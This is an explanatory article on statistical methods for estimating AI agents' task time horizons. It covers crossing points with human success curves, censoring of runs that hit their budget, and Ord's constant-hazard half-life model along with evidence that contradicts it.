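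*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring AI against the human success rate. It defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI model is more reliable than the human baseliners, which is where their logistic success curves cross. The argument is that people also succeed less often on long tasks, so it is unfair to require a 50% success rate from a model when people manage only 30%. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period.

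Much of the difference comes from the geometry of the curves. If A stands for the AI model and H for the human baseliners, the curves cross at the length t* for which

log t* = (β_A × log h_A − β_H × log h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

Suppose the model and people both have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, with a slope β of 0.7 for the model and 0.5 for people. Their success curves then cross at 1.5 hours. If the model's 50% horizon doubles to three hours, the crossing point moves to about 17 hours, an elevenfold increase. If the model's slope were 0.6 instead, it would move to 96 hours. If the slopes were equal, the curves would not cross after the doubling, and the horizon would be infinite.

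The crossing point therefore magnifies errors as much as it magnifies progress. In the example with a slope of 0.7, overestimating the model's 50% horizon by 10% moves the crossing point by about 40%. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, an exchange about the proposal, takes its title from a horizon of more than 800,000 years. The proposal's author replied that the horizons are quite sensitive to the human data, but that a stronger human baseline only moved the expected date of human-level performance from early to late 2026.

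That reply makes the date look more stable than the horizons, but both depend on why the baseliners failed. If many gave up because of the pay scheme, the human curve is too low, and the model appears to overtake people earlier than it does. A study for this comparison would have to give people a reason to keep trying. RE-Bench comes closer, since everyone works for about eight hours and the standard is the average human score. If scores are spread evenly around that average, about half the people meet the standard, so the design itself sets their 50% horizon at eight hours.

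### Agents that run out of budget

METR limits the time and tokens that an agent can use in each run. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A run that reaches a limit without a correct solution counts as a failure, as does one that ends in a wrong answer. Before publishing, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens.

Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. It succeeds in four runs, submits a wrong answer in two and runs out of budget in four. Its success rate within the budget is 40%. Leaving out the unfinished runs would raise this to 67%, but that would repeat the mistake of timing only participants who finish, because the unfinished runs were probably harder for the agent.

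To measure what the agent can do with more compute, it is better to treat the four unfinished runs as censored than as failures. They might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The analyst would then have to extrapolate beyond the limit or run the agent again with a larger budget. Rerunning is simpler, because an agent, unlike a tired person, can easily be given more time.

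*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) reports 20 new attempts, each with a limit of 60 model calls, at four tasks that an agent had failed in every 30-call run. One succeeded at call 17, and none succeeded after call 30. In 17 attempts, the agent gave three invalid responses in a row, usually after call 30. Assuming that unfinished runs would succeed at the earlier rate if continued would have been too generous here. With so few attempts, though, the true rate of late success could be as high as about 14%.

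Censoring is also useful when runs have different limits. If one agent gets two million tokens and another gets four million, counting every unfinished run as a failure favours the second. A survival curve lets researchers compare both at two million tokens. Researchers should also treat a run stopped by a server crash as censored, or repeat it as METR does, because the agent did not cause the crash.

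*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies these methods to a different event, an agent making a "claim". Agents could make a claim at any of 20 steps, and doing so ended the episode. The researchers treated agents that never made a claim as censored and reported Kaplan-Meier curves and RMST, which here is the average number of steps before a claim.

An agent's budget should ideally have some practical meaning, as an eight-hour limit does for office workers. One option is to set it at the cost of hiring a person to do the same task. Kwa and colleagues valued an expert's time at about $144 an hour, which would give an agent about $287 for a two-hour task. In their data, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost, so agents could have spent much more on difficult tasks and still been competitive.

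Agents can also give up before the budget runs out. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failures by OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and found that it had abandoned the task too soon in 16. METR counts such attempts as failures, although it leaves out people who give up early. Counting the agent's early exits as failures is defensible if the aim is to test it as it normally behaves, because giving up too early is one of its weaknesses. But if a small change to its instructions would keep it working, the failures are better evidence about the setup than about what the model can do.

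### Ord's half-life model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. His model applies survival analysis to failure instead of completion. An agent "survives" for as long as it has not made a fatal mistake, and the clock runs in human time, so a two-hour task gives it twice as many chances to fail as a one-hour task. If the hazard of failure is constant, the success rate on a task of length t is

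success rate = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive material. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at one length succeeds 64% of the time at twice that length.

The model also gives horizons for other success rates. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is 0.15h, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

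The next table compares Ord's curve with two alternatives for an agent with a one-hour horizon. The Weibull curve has a shape parameter of 0.75, so the hazard falls as tasks get longer.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.75 | Logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 14% | 20% |
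| 8 hours | 0.4% | 4% | 11% |

The Weibull and ordinary logistic curves are similar up to the horizon but differ greatly on much longer tasks. In METR's March analysis, they predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well, so these data provide little evidence about which is right.

### Does a constant hazard fit later models?

The 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's constant-hazard model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was fairly close, at 15 minutes compared with a predicted 19. For Opus 4.6, METR's March figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, while Ord's model predicts nearly four hours.

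Part of that gap may come from errors in the human times. If METR overestimates the lengths of some tasks and underestimates others, the success curve looks flatter than it is, which lowers the 80% horizon relative to the 50% one. After correcting for this, METR estimated horizons of about 7 hours 40 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 15 minutes at 80%. The correction raises the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.10 to 0.17, about half of the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts.

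The 80% horizon is disputed. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double it, but *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high, because METR calculates them for a task of typical difficulty and hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. That analysis treats the human times as exact, so it probably understates its uncertainty.

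A second problem for Ord's model is that success rates vary too much among tasks of the same length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so if every task had the same constant hazard, its success rate on each of these tasks would have been between 40% and 63%. In six independent runs per task, it would then have had the same result every time on at most about 7% of them, not about two-thirds.

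The difficulty of a task for AI models also does not rise steadily with the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI models and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a one-hour horizon would instead succeed on 98% of 2-minute tasks and only 71% of 30-minute ones.

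Ord no longer assumes a constant hazard. Zhao reports that Ord concluded in 2026 that the hazard "systematically" declines as a task goes on. Weibull curves fitted by Gus Hamilton also suggest a declining hazard, with a shape parameter between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people.

This conclusion does not follow, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same falling curve, as in Zhao's simulation. Such a mix can produce a logistic curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6. The success curve therefore rules out Ord's original model, in which every task has the same constant hazard, but not a version in which the constant differs between tasks.

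Repeated runs provide a better test of whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, succeeding in all of four runs is exactly as likely as succeeding once on an equally difficult task four times as long. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 on average. This suggests that the hazard rises during a task, contrary to Ord's later view.

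That result also depends on whether the analysis includes tasks whose lengths METR estimated rather than timed. Zhao found evidence of a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models when using all the tasks in the newer collection. When Zhao used only the tasks with human timings, the evidence was not statistically clear for any of the ten. Zhao could not tell whether the difference came from errors in the estimated lengths or from different kinds of tasks in the two sets.

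A deeper problem with using human task length as a clock is that it assumes the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard for the agent as a separate one-hour task. Zhao tested the same idea with chains of simple arithmetic, where each step used the previous answer. In one experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times each at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same problem continued to step 48. A later experiment showed that most of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

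OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed an even larger drop on longer versions of the same problems. Arithmetic chains are much simpler than METR's software tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if long software projects also have longer instructions and more files to read, an agent's success rate on one-hour tasks will overstate its chance of getting through the first hour of an eight-hour task.
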